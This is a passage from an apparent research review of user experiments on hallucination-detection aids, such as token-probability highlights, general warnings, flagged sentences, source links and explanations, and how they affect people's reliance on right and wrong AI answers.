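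In longer explanatory texts, the problem may involve more than one word. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in AI-written biographies and explanations. The participants marked words, sentences, whole paragraphs and contradictions between sentences. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected in 1968", a conflict that shading either year would not explain.

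Mei and colleagues then built a tool that groups doubtful content into a ranked list of things to check, gives the reason for each doubt and suggests what to do about it. In a test, 18 people with limited time to check a text did so more efficiently and reported less workload with this tool than with ordinary confidence markings.

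## Coloured highlights and written warnings in search and reasoning tasks

In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, red shading on uncertain words made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. In an experiment on choosing a car, red marks more than doubled the share of people who avoided the model's mistake. The car experiment is some of the best evidence for any detection aid, but its marks and its model performed unusually well.

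### A wrong figure for cargo space

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that they ran a city delivery service and had to choose between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every question had a correct answer. The researchers ran the experiments in spring 2023, using models that are now old.

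In the first experiment, 90 people made five of these choices. Some used a search engine that returned links, and others used a tool that returned written answers from GPT-3.5. The model was usually right about the first four pairs of vehicles. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, making the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

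On the first four questions, people with the model chose correctly about as often as people with the search engine (95% against 92%) and took about half as long. On the 4Runner question, only 47% of people with the model chose correctly, against 93% of people with the search engine. All 51 people with the model chose the car that its answers favoured, which was the right choice for the 24 who got accurate answers and the wrong one for the 27 who got inaccurate answers. None of those 27 went back to check any figures. Afterwards, people rated the model's results as reliable as the search engine's.

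### Red and green figures

In the second experiment, 120 people answered three questions, the last about the 4Runner. Everyone used the model, this time the older GPT-3, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. Another saw each measurement in green if its token probability was above 50% and in red otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks.

The researchers also controlled when the model made mistakes. They gave it the true measurements for every query except the first one on the 4Runner question. The first answer to that question therefore often contained wrong figures highlighted in red, but a second query usually produced the right ones.

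| | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice on the 4Runner question | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries per question, first two questions | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Queries on the 4Runner question | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reliability of the results (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Search experience (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

On the first two questions, accuracy was high in all three groups. On the 4Runner question, both kinds of marks raised accuracy significantly. Each group had only about 40 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from red and green marks runs from about 12 to 52 percentage points.

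Both groups that saw marks took significantly longer than the plain-text group on the 4Runner question, and the group that saw red and green marks was also slightly slower on the first two questions.

Most of the gain came from extra queries. Many people began by asking the model for the whole comparison at once. Among those with marks, 5 of 24 followed up on the second question, where the model's answer was right, and 15 of 31 followed up on the 4Runner question. Among those without marks, 2 of 19 followed up on either question, and all 19 got the 4Runner question wrong. The marks therefore led people to check more where checking was useful, though about half of those with marks still accepted the first answer to the 4Runner question.

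Despite this benefit, people who saw the marks rated the tool slightly lower than people who did not, but the differences were not significant. A company choosing between the displays based only on user ratings would have had no reason to add the marks.

The experiment came close to testing a perfect aid. The model had the true figures for the first two questions, so its right answers were unlikely to be marked red, and the experiment can't show how people react when many red marks are false alarms. The second query was also unusually helpful, because a real model that always confuses the two cargo figures would give the same wrong number again, perhaps in green. The result also depends on one faulty question, which always came last.

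### The same kind of marks on reasoning and estimates

Bo and colleagues also based their highlights on token probabilities, but they gave people harder tasks. Each of their 397 participants answered two questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered each question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers.

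Each group of about 100 people saw the advice in one of four forms. The first was plain, the second had red and pink highlights, and the third ended with the reminder to verify. The fourth was an *implicit answer*, which either argued for an option without naming it or left out the last step of a calculation.

One LSAT passage said that astronomers had searched with very sensitive instruments for a neutron star after a supernova in 1987 and found none. It concluded that supernovas of that size don't always leave a neutron star behind. Participants had to pick the statement that best supported this argument. The correct answer was that such instruments had detected neutron stars much farther away. In one sample of wrong advice, the recommended answer was that scientists had watched this supernova in progress. A reader can reject that advice by examining the argument carefully, without outside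 facts.

The table covers the LSAT cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio, which is the researchers' own measure, is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give d' (how well people told right advice from wrong) and c (how reluctant they were to follow any advice).

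| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlights | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). Highlights significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people with highlights also followed right advice less often, so most of the effect was on how readily they followed advice at all.

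The ratio can rise even if people's judgement stays the same. If people with plain advice kept their d' of 0.26 but became so reluctant that they followed only 30% of the right advice, they would follow about 22% of the wrong advice, and the ratio would rise from 1.17 to 1.39. The reminder's result is more convincing because people followed slightly more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

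The result is still tentative, because only about a quarter of the LSAT trials, or about 50 per group, had a wrong first answer followed by correct advice. If all decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reminder's effect on d' is about −0.15 to 1.0.

In the jar task, whether advice was helpful depended on the person's first guess. For a jar of 403 chickpeas, advice of 544 was more accurate than a first guess of 150, but not more accurate than a first guess of 300. Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice, so a person who went from 300 to 422 had moved halfway. The next table counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway.

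| | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Reminder to verify | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Highlights | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Implicit answer | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

Here the reminder made people follow less advice of both kinds, and d' stayed the same. None of the aids significantly raised the ratio at this cut-off or at the two others the researchers tried. The implicit answer did worst, perhaps because people had to finish the sum themselves to find out what the advice was. They spent nearly twice as long on the implicit answer as on plain advice, relative to the time they took over their own first estimate.

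Highlights also had drawbacks that the reliance figures don't measure. People who saw highlights spent longer on the advice than people who saw plain advice, and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The reminder took almost no extra time. When people who saw the reminder switched to the model's answer, their confidence rose less if that answer was wrong than if it was right.

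### Why the highlights helped with cars and not with reasoning

At least three differences between the experiments could explain the results.

One difference may be how well the highlights matched the errors. Spatharioti and colleagues made red highlights appear mainly where the model lacked the true figures. Bo and colleagues chose which option the advice would recommend, so that they could show both right and wrong advice. A model told to defend an option will probably assign a high probability to the words that name it, so the mistake itself is not highlighted. Bo and colleagues did not report how often the highlighted words were the mistaken ones.

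The experiments also differed in how easily people could check an answer. In the car experiment, one more query was usually enough. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, and the advice was fixed text, so participants couldn't ask the model follow-up questions. They could reread the LSAT passage, but they couldn't see most of the beans in the jars.

The tasks also differed in how easily an error could be marked. A wrong cargo figure is a single number in a known place. In a bad argument, each word can be reasonable and the fault can lie in how one claim is supposed to support the next, so there may be no particular word to mark.

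Comparing the two experiments can't separate these explanations, because the experiments differed in all three respects, as well as in the model and the procedure. Only Bo and colleagues had people commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In the car experiment, people without marks could also have sent a second query, but few did, so an easy check was not enough without something to prompt people to use it. And if the reminder did help on the LSAT questions, people could improve there without outside sources, so the lack of sources can't be the whole reason highlights did so little.

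Other experiments suggest that the accuracy of the marks matters. Accurate marks helped in the puzzle game used by Poelitz and colleagues and the coding tasks used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but marks based on the model's own uncertainty did not. The shading tested by Villavicencio and colleagues did not improve people's judgement either, although the questions were factual and participants could search the web. Factual questions and a way to check the answers are therefore not enough if the marks are poor.

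These experiments don't show whether the effect of marks depends on the type of task, because none compared equally accurate marks on facts and on reasoning. They also only partly show whether the effect depends on people being able to check the answer. Accurate hedges helped in the puzzle game even though most participants couldn't see the board to check. But those participants could reject a doubtful move, whereas someone who doubts a cargo figure still needs the correct figure to know which car is better.

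### General warnings can change what people believe

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a general warning makes people better at spotting false answers. They had GPT-3.5 write one true answer and two false ones, a "minor" and a "major" hallucination, to each of 54 general questions. When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the minor hallucination was pale violet, and the major one was neon green.

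The 419 participants, all in the United States, each rated 18 answers, six of each kind. For about half of them, every answer came with a line warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered people's ratings of false answers without changing their ratings of true ones, so it helped them distinguish the two. The effect was small, however. With the warning, people detected 32% of minor hallucinations, up from 25%, and 57% of major ones, up from 48%.

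*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 208 Korean adults. A warning about hallucinations reduced their acceptance of false statements by 0.45 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on their acceptance of true ones. The warning worked better on people who like effortful thinking.

Both results make sense if a warning prompts people to use knowledge they already have. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, ratings fell most for the most absurd answers. The researchers had asked the model for falsehoods, and two thirds of the answers were false, so a suspicious reader had many errors to find. The 4Runner's cargo figure was wrong but plausible, and nothing in the text would have confirmed a reader's suspicion.

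A warning can also change people's opinion of AI in general without helping them judge a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which information about the source of a text made people more sceptical of AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that AI had written.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer warning. They assigned 500 American adults to one of five groups. The comparison group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of it in a chatbot's reply. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and two of these groups also read about how language models work. Everyone then saw the same five health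 conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2.

People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information than those who had not (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while the explanations of how models work had no significant additional effect. But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health questions (3.85 against 3.97, not a significant difference). Those who had read the cards were more confident than those who had not among people who knew more about AI, but less confident among people who liked analytical thinking less.

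The cards also affected some uses more than others. People became less comfortable using AI, relative to web search, for medical questions and for help with an impairment or health condition. Their preferences for lifestyle advice and for company when lonely did not change significantly. This pattern may be sensible, but the experiment can't confirm that, because participants didn't have to decide whether a particular answer was right. Every group saw a warning, so the results also don't show whether the usual line has any effect.

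### Effects on decisions are less clear

Nahar and colleagues let participants like, dislike or share each answer before rating its accuracy. Participants disliked 31% of answers with the warning and 27% without it, and the increase occurred only for false answers. The warning did not significantly reduce how often they liked or shared false answers. They shared only 11% of major hallucinations and 15% of true answers, so the warning could not have reduced sharing by much. People may also share a strange claim because it is amusing, which makes sharing a poor measure of whether they would rely on it.

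*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 186 fourth-year medical students made a more relevant decision. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that always argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answers. One group also saw the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info".

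Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title overstates this evidence. Students rarely followed the advice even without the warning, so the warning could hardly have made them follow it much less often. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses. Neither the student's first choice nor the advice was clearly wrong, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. The warning had no detectable effect on how often students followed advice, but the experiment did not test whether a warning would help them reject bad advice. The warning may have made students think more. Of those who kept their diagnosis, 60% in the warning group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared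 with 51% in the other group (p = 0.059).

Of these experiments, only the one by Bo and colleagues recorded separately how often people followed right advice and wrong advice. Its reminder may have improved decisions on the LSAT questions, where the passage contained everything needed to find the error, but it did not improve them on the jar task, where closer attention could reveal little. This fits the pattern in the belief studies, although two tasks are too few to establish it.

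The benefit may also fade with repetition. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes, while a regular chatbot user sees the same line under every conversation for months. The researchers expect people to learn to ignore a fixed warning, and suggest showing one only when errors are especially likely. The warning would then be a detection aid, and would depend on a detector that sometimes raises false alarms and misses errors.

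A company without a detector could tell users which kinds of question its system tends to get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions improved both error checking and appropriate reliance in three areas. These descriptions don't show whether a particular answer is right, but they give people a reason to check some answers more carefully than others.

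## Highlighted errors in company documents: better scores, misleading preferences

When a detector checks an answer against a company's own documents, the display can show both the location and the type of a possible error. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested how much of this information helps.

### A quiz about an invented company

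The researchers had GPT-5 write documents about a fictional company, on subjects from cloud servers to accounting, so that nobody could answer from memory. GPT-5 also wrote 100 questions and answers based on these documents. The researchers planted errors of one or both of these types in 63 of the answers:

- An *intrinsic hallucination* contradicts the source.
- An *extrinsic hallucination* adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

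One answer had both kinds of error. The company's policy was to connect its cloud networks through a central hub and to allow direct links only in limited cases. The answer gave this policy correctly, then reversed it in the next sentence. It later added that the company would phase out direct links because of new audit standards, a plan that was not in the document. A reader can correct the reversed policy by checking the document, but can't tell from it whether the phase-out plan is true.

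Twelve people each worked through 80 answers, 20 with each of four displays, for a total of 960 trials. They had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions about the document, which they could open with a button. The researchers rotated the displays so that each answer appeared with every display.

The first display was plain text. The second highlighted every sentence that the detector flagged in one colour, and the third used different colours for the two types of error. The fourth added a panel that quoted the relevant part of the source and explained the problem. All three highlighted displays used the same flags.

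| | Plain text | One colour | Two colours | Two colours and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions correct | 78.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| Questions about contradicted statements | 70.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Questions about unsupported statements | 72.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Questions about error-free content | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Source views per 20 answers | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
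| Average time, if finished within the limit | 153 s | 153 s | 162 s | 166 s |
| Ran out of time | 9.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

All three highlighted displays significantly improved scores, mostly on questions about the planted errors. Scores on questions about error-free content did not fall, so there is no sign that the highlights made people doubt correct passages. But the quiz did not ask people to accept or reject the answers, so it didn't measure how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

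The second colour raised scores by three percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.17), and increased the time on completed trials by about 11%. The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. The confidence interval ranges from a drop of about six points to a gain of about four.

The explanations helped less than one might expect, given that the panel often quoted the passage that corrected the error. People opened the source less often when they had the panel, although the evidence for this drop is weak (p = 0.06). Some said the explanations let them answer immediately or served as extracts from the source, so fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. Unlike the argument diagram in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, which contained only the model's own reasoning, this panel showed readers part of the document.

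### People preferred the fullest display

After the experiment, participants ranked the four displays by usefulness. Overall, the displays ranked higher with each addition, from plain text at the bottom to explanations at the top. The correlation between each participant's ranking and this order averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean that everyone chose exactly this order.

Kamei and colleagues call the mismatch a "performance-perception gap", but it is limited to the explanations, which people clearly preferred even though their scores did not measurably improve. Highlights beat plain text in both the rankings and the scores. The forced ranking didn't allow ties or show how strong anyone's preference was, and the researchers did not test whether the people who most liked the explanations did worse with them.

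The ratings people gave during the experiment are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to choose a display by asking users. No rating differed clearly between displays. People gave plain text the highest average rating for how easy it was to judge whether an answer was correct (4.42 out of 7, against 3.67 with one colour), although they made the most mistakes with it. With 12 people, the difference in ratings may be noise, but a company that relied on them would have missed an improvement of up to nine points in accuracy.

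People can also underrate highlights that help them. In a study by Sarti and colleagues, professional translators corrected more planted errors with highlights, but generally did not find the highlights useful. Several called them "more of an eye distraction". Of the six who saw highlights based on other translators' corrections, only one said they made editing faster and easier.

### When the highlights are wrong

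After the main experiment, Kamei and colleagues gave the same people 20 new answers with two-colour highlights, but reversed the detector's labels on ten of them. People got 78.6% of the questions right when the labels were reversed and 90.0% when they were not (p = 0.04). Kamei and colleagues found no clear increase in how often people opened the source when the labels were wrong.

Part of this difference may come from the questions, because the ten answers with reversed labels were different from the ten with correct labels, and the researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty. Everyone also did this part last, so they may have been tired, more skilled at the task, or used to trusting the colours after seeing mostly accurate ones. New users might be more careful.

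The 78.6% is close to the 78.1% that people scored with plain text in the main experiment, but the two scores come from different questions. Nobody saw the ten answers without highlights, so the probe can't show whether wrong highlights are worse than none.

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) varied the quality of the highlights shown to online workers classifying texts. Good highlights often saved time but did not make workers more accurate than they were with plain text, and bad highlights could lower accuracy. Mixing good and bad highlights slowed decisions more than using only bad ones, perhaps because workers can learn to ignore highlights that never help.

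An explanation could make a wrong flag more convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people with no evidence. Kamei and colleagues did not test reversed labels with explanations.

### How far the benefit generalises

The experiment tested highlights under favourable conditions. The detector, also GPT-5, labelled 96.5% of sentences correctly. It flagged every planted error and wrongly flagged only 19 of the 501 supported sentences. But GPT-5 had also generated the test material, and nobody independently checked the labels. Detectors may do less well at finding errors marked by human readers. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector flagged at least part of 74.9% of these errors, although GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human labels.

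Even this detector's few false alarms add up when an answer has several sentences. It flagged 81 of the 100 answers, though only 63 contained a planted error, so about half of the 37 error-free answers had a false alarm. Errors were so common that 78% of flagged answers still contained one. If only 10% of answers contained an error and the detector performed equally well, about 19% of flagged answers would contain one, and readers might start to ignore the highlights.

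Participants could always open the source with one click, and they knew from the quiz questions which facts to look for. An employee reading a summary has no such questions, and her system may have retrieved the wrong document. Highlights could help her less because checking is harder, or more because nothing else directs her attention. As in the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, the highlights helped when they were accurate and checking was easy.

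The study also had only 12 participants. Their 960 trials give a fairly precise estimate for these 12 people, but the statistical model did not allow each display's benefit to vary from person to person. The published confidence intervals therefore probably understate how much the benefit could differ in another group.

### Higher trust in the same wrong answer

Two studies from IBM had many more participants but relied more on participants' opinions. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, recruited 208 employees for two experiments. In the first, 104 people saw an answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of it wrong, next to a source text. Participants rated a plain version and then six marked versions with the same wording. The marks covered either phrases or single terms. Some versions coloured everything on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the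 doubtful parts, and some added numerical scores.

The second experiment used a medical question and a question about human resources. These are some of the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Films | Medical and human resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the AI system** | | |
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 |
| A score on every term | 3.54 | 2.94 |
| **Ease of checking accuracy** | | |
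| Plain text | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| A score on every term | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Trust rose significantly with all six marked versions in the first experiment and five in the second, although the answers were no more accurate. This could be reasonable, because a system that marks its own errors deserves more trust. But trust could also rise because the colours look professional, or because people become more willing to believe the wrong phrases. Participants never had to accept or reject a statement, so we can't use the ratings to distinguish between these explanations.

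The plain version always came first, so people had already read the answer when they rated the marked versions. The researchers had also just explained the scores to them. Some of the increase may come from this familiarity.

Do and colleagues suggest that the marks helped people adjust their trust appropriately. People who first rated the answer as inaccurate came to trust the system more, while those who first rated it as accurate came to trust it less. But people chosen for unusually high or low first ratings tend to move towards the average when they rate again, even if nothing has changed. The groups that first rated the answer as accurate also had only 17 and 13 people.

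The ease ratings help identify cluttered designs. In the second experiment, people found the text significantly harder to check with a score on every term than with no marks. Colouring every phrase made checking seem significantly easier only in the first experiment. Even when a design does save effort, it may not improve judgement. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, coloured facts made students faster but worse at catching wrong answers.

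People ranked coloured phrases as their favourite display in both experiments. These rankings could help a developer choose between displays that work equally well, or predict which one people will leave switched on, but they can't show that the display works.

### Hiding doubtful text instead of marking it

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) also measured decisions. Its 148 participants, again from IBM, each read four short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

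One group read the plain text. The others saw highlights on the wrong facts, highlights on the right facts, text with the wrong facts removed, or text with the wrong facts made vague (for example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s"). Human annotators had already labelled the facts, so the wrong-fact highlights were close to a perfect aid.

| | Plain text | Wrong facts highlighted | Right facts highlighted | Wrong facts removed | Wrong facts made vague |
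|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Felt they knew when the AI might be wrong (1–5) | 3.26 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.12 | 2.97 |
| Opened the Wikipedia link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

People who saw incorrect facts highlighted made the fewest correct judgements, even though following the highlights would have given them the right answer. Their accuracy was 12 points lower than that of people who saw plain text, but this difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 points lower to 3 points higher. They also opened the link least often, but link use did not differ significantly between the groups.

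Their ratings did not reveal a problem. They trusted the system about as much as the plain-text group did and gave the highest average rating for knowing when the AI might be wrong, though the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. A researcher looking only at the trust ratings might have concluded that these highlights made no difference, and one looking only at the ratings of understanding might have thought they helped.

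Removing wrong facts or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting them, and to significantly higher trust than plain text. The higher trust was justified because the answers contained fewer errors. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, trust rose even though the errors stayed in the text, so a higher trust rating alone doesn't show whether an answer has improved.

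A real detector would hide some correct facts along with the errors, just as withholding doubtful answers loses some right ones. Do and Geyer's results therefore show the value of hiding known errors, not of hiding everything an imperfect detector flags.

### HILL, an early prototype

*HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that shows how a design based on users' wishes can inspire confidence without a good detector. The researchers asked nine people which features of several mock-ups were most helpful, then built a tool with many of those features, including source links and a numerical confidence score. The tool prompted ChatGPT 3.5 to find errors in its own answer and rate the answer's accuracy. This rating made up half of the confidence score. The rest came from the number of errors found, the number of working source links, and ratings of political bias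 and commercial interest.

On 128 test questions, HILL flagged 24 of 38 wrong answers but also 28 of 90 right ones. Its average confidence score was 82.4 for wrong answers and 83.8 for right ones, so the score barely distinguished the two. Yet 16 of the 17 people in a survey agreed that HILL made factual statements easier to check. They also said they were less critical of its statements than of ChatGPT's (3.76 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale). Leiser and colleagues recognised that this could increase over-reliance when HILL missed an error, but they did not measure its effect on people's decisions.

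## Sources, contradictions and explanations as alternatives to a score

A confidence score rates an answer but gives users nothing to check it with. Links, quoted passages and explanations give them material to judge the answer themselves, and a product can show these without any detector. A detection aid is worth building only if it helps users more than these do.

### Watching people use ChatGPT

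Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now old. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open links in the replies, but could not search the web themselves. Three of the researchers had also worked on the hedging experiment with medical questions.

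ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases and wrong in 13. People's final answers agreed with it in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident in those nine wrong answers (6.15 out of 7) as in the 33 correct ones (5.97).

Questioning the chatbot further rarely helped. When people repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation, they gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

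Participants said they used explanations, contradictions and sources to judge replies. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant noticed only after checking the sources. Participants overcame a wrong reply 11 times in total, and had checked sources in seven of those cases.

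### Explanations and sources, with right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. The reply was right or wrong, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. Each person saw each of the eight combinations once. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend. The links came from the search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant pages.

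In the table, d' (how well people told right answers from wrong ones) and c (how reluctant they were to accept answers in general) are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d' | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
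| c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Rated quality of the justification, right answers (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rated quality of the justification, wrong answers (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question, wrong answers | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |
| Time per question, right answers | 63 s | 65 s | 74 s | 78 s |
| Time per question, wrong answers | 53 s | 63 s | 83 s | 86 s |

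The negative d' values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because many of the chosen questions had a correct answer that sounds unlikely.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Without links, people rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, so the explanations gave them little help in telling right answers from wrong. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

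Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, links added about 30 seconds when the answer was wrong, where the extra time was more useful, and 11 seconds when it was right.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown links alone, but the best choice depends on how often the model is right. At these acceptance rates, adding an explanation to the links would lead to a higher share of correct decisions if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, people would decide correctly on 69% of questions with links and an explanation, 65% with links alone and 58% with neither, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer.

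### Most people never opened a link

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one on all four questions that had links. When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them.

People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Those who clicked may have been more careful or already suspicious. They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). Across right and wrong answers together, their accuracy was 11 percentage points higher. If the links caused all of that gain, people got roughly one more correct answer for every ten extra minutes they spent.

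The presence of links also affected people who didn't use them to check anything. Some participants said that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had none. The researchers had assigned links regardless of whether the answer was right, so a missing link was no evidence of an error. Source icons that don't open a source, like those in the screenshots by Warren and colleagues, can only make an answer seem more credible, because readers can't use them to check it.

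Other studies suggest that links may help less in ordinary products. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of any chatbot.

Real references are also less reliable than those in the experiment. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 models. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked, and the pages were usually on topic. Yet the share of cited claims that the page supported ranged from 24% to 77%. A user who opens a link and sees a relevant title may accept an unsupported claim unless they read the page.

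### Contradictions that readers could see

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

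People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002) and 73% of those with no explanation. Contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining a wrong answer, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

The researchers had not added the contradictions themselves, so the comparison is between different questions, only three of which had a contradiction. None of the explanations for right answers contained one, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction in a minor detail would make people reject a right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions automatically, which would need a contradiction detector and an experiment to test whether the highlighting helps.

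### Problems that users could not solve

An explanation may matter more when the user has no source to consult and can't work out the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the reasoning but were unlikely to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

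There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the long working text the model writes before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an explanation arguing for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Judgements correct |
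|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4% |

Only the one-sided arguments clearly increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted, by about four percentage points. The two-sided arguments reduced that share by about seven points. Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided version raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but in their figures the summaries also did both, to a smaller degree.

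The table gives little support to their further conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. With traces, people accepted many more right answers but about the same share of wrong ones. They judged answers as accurately as people shown two-sided arguments, and the two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers.

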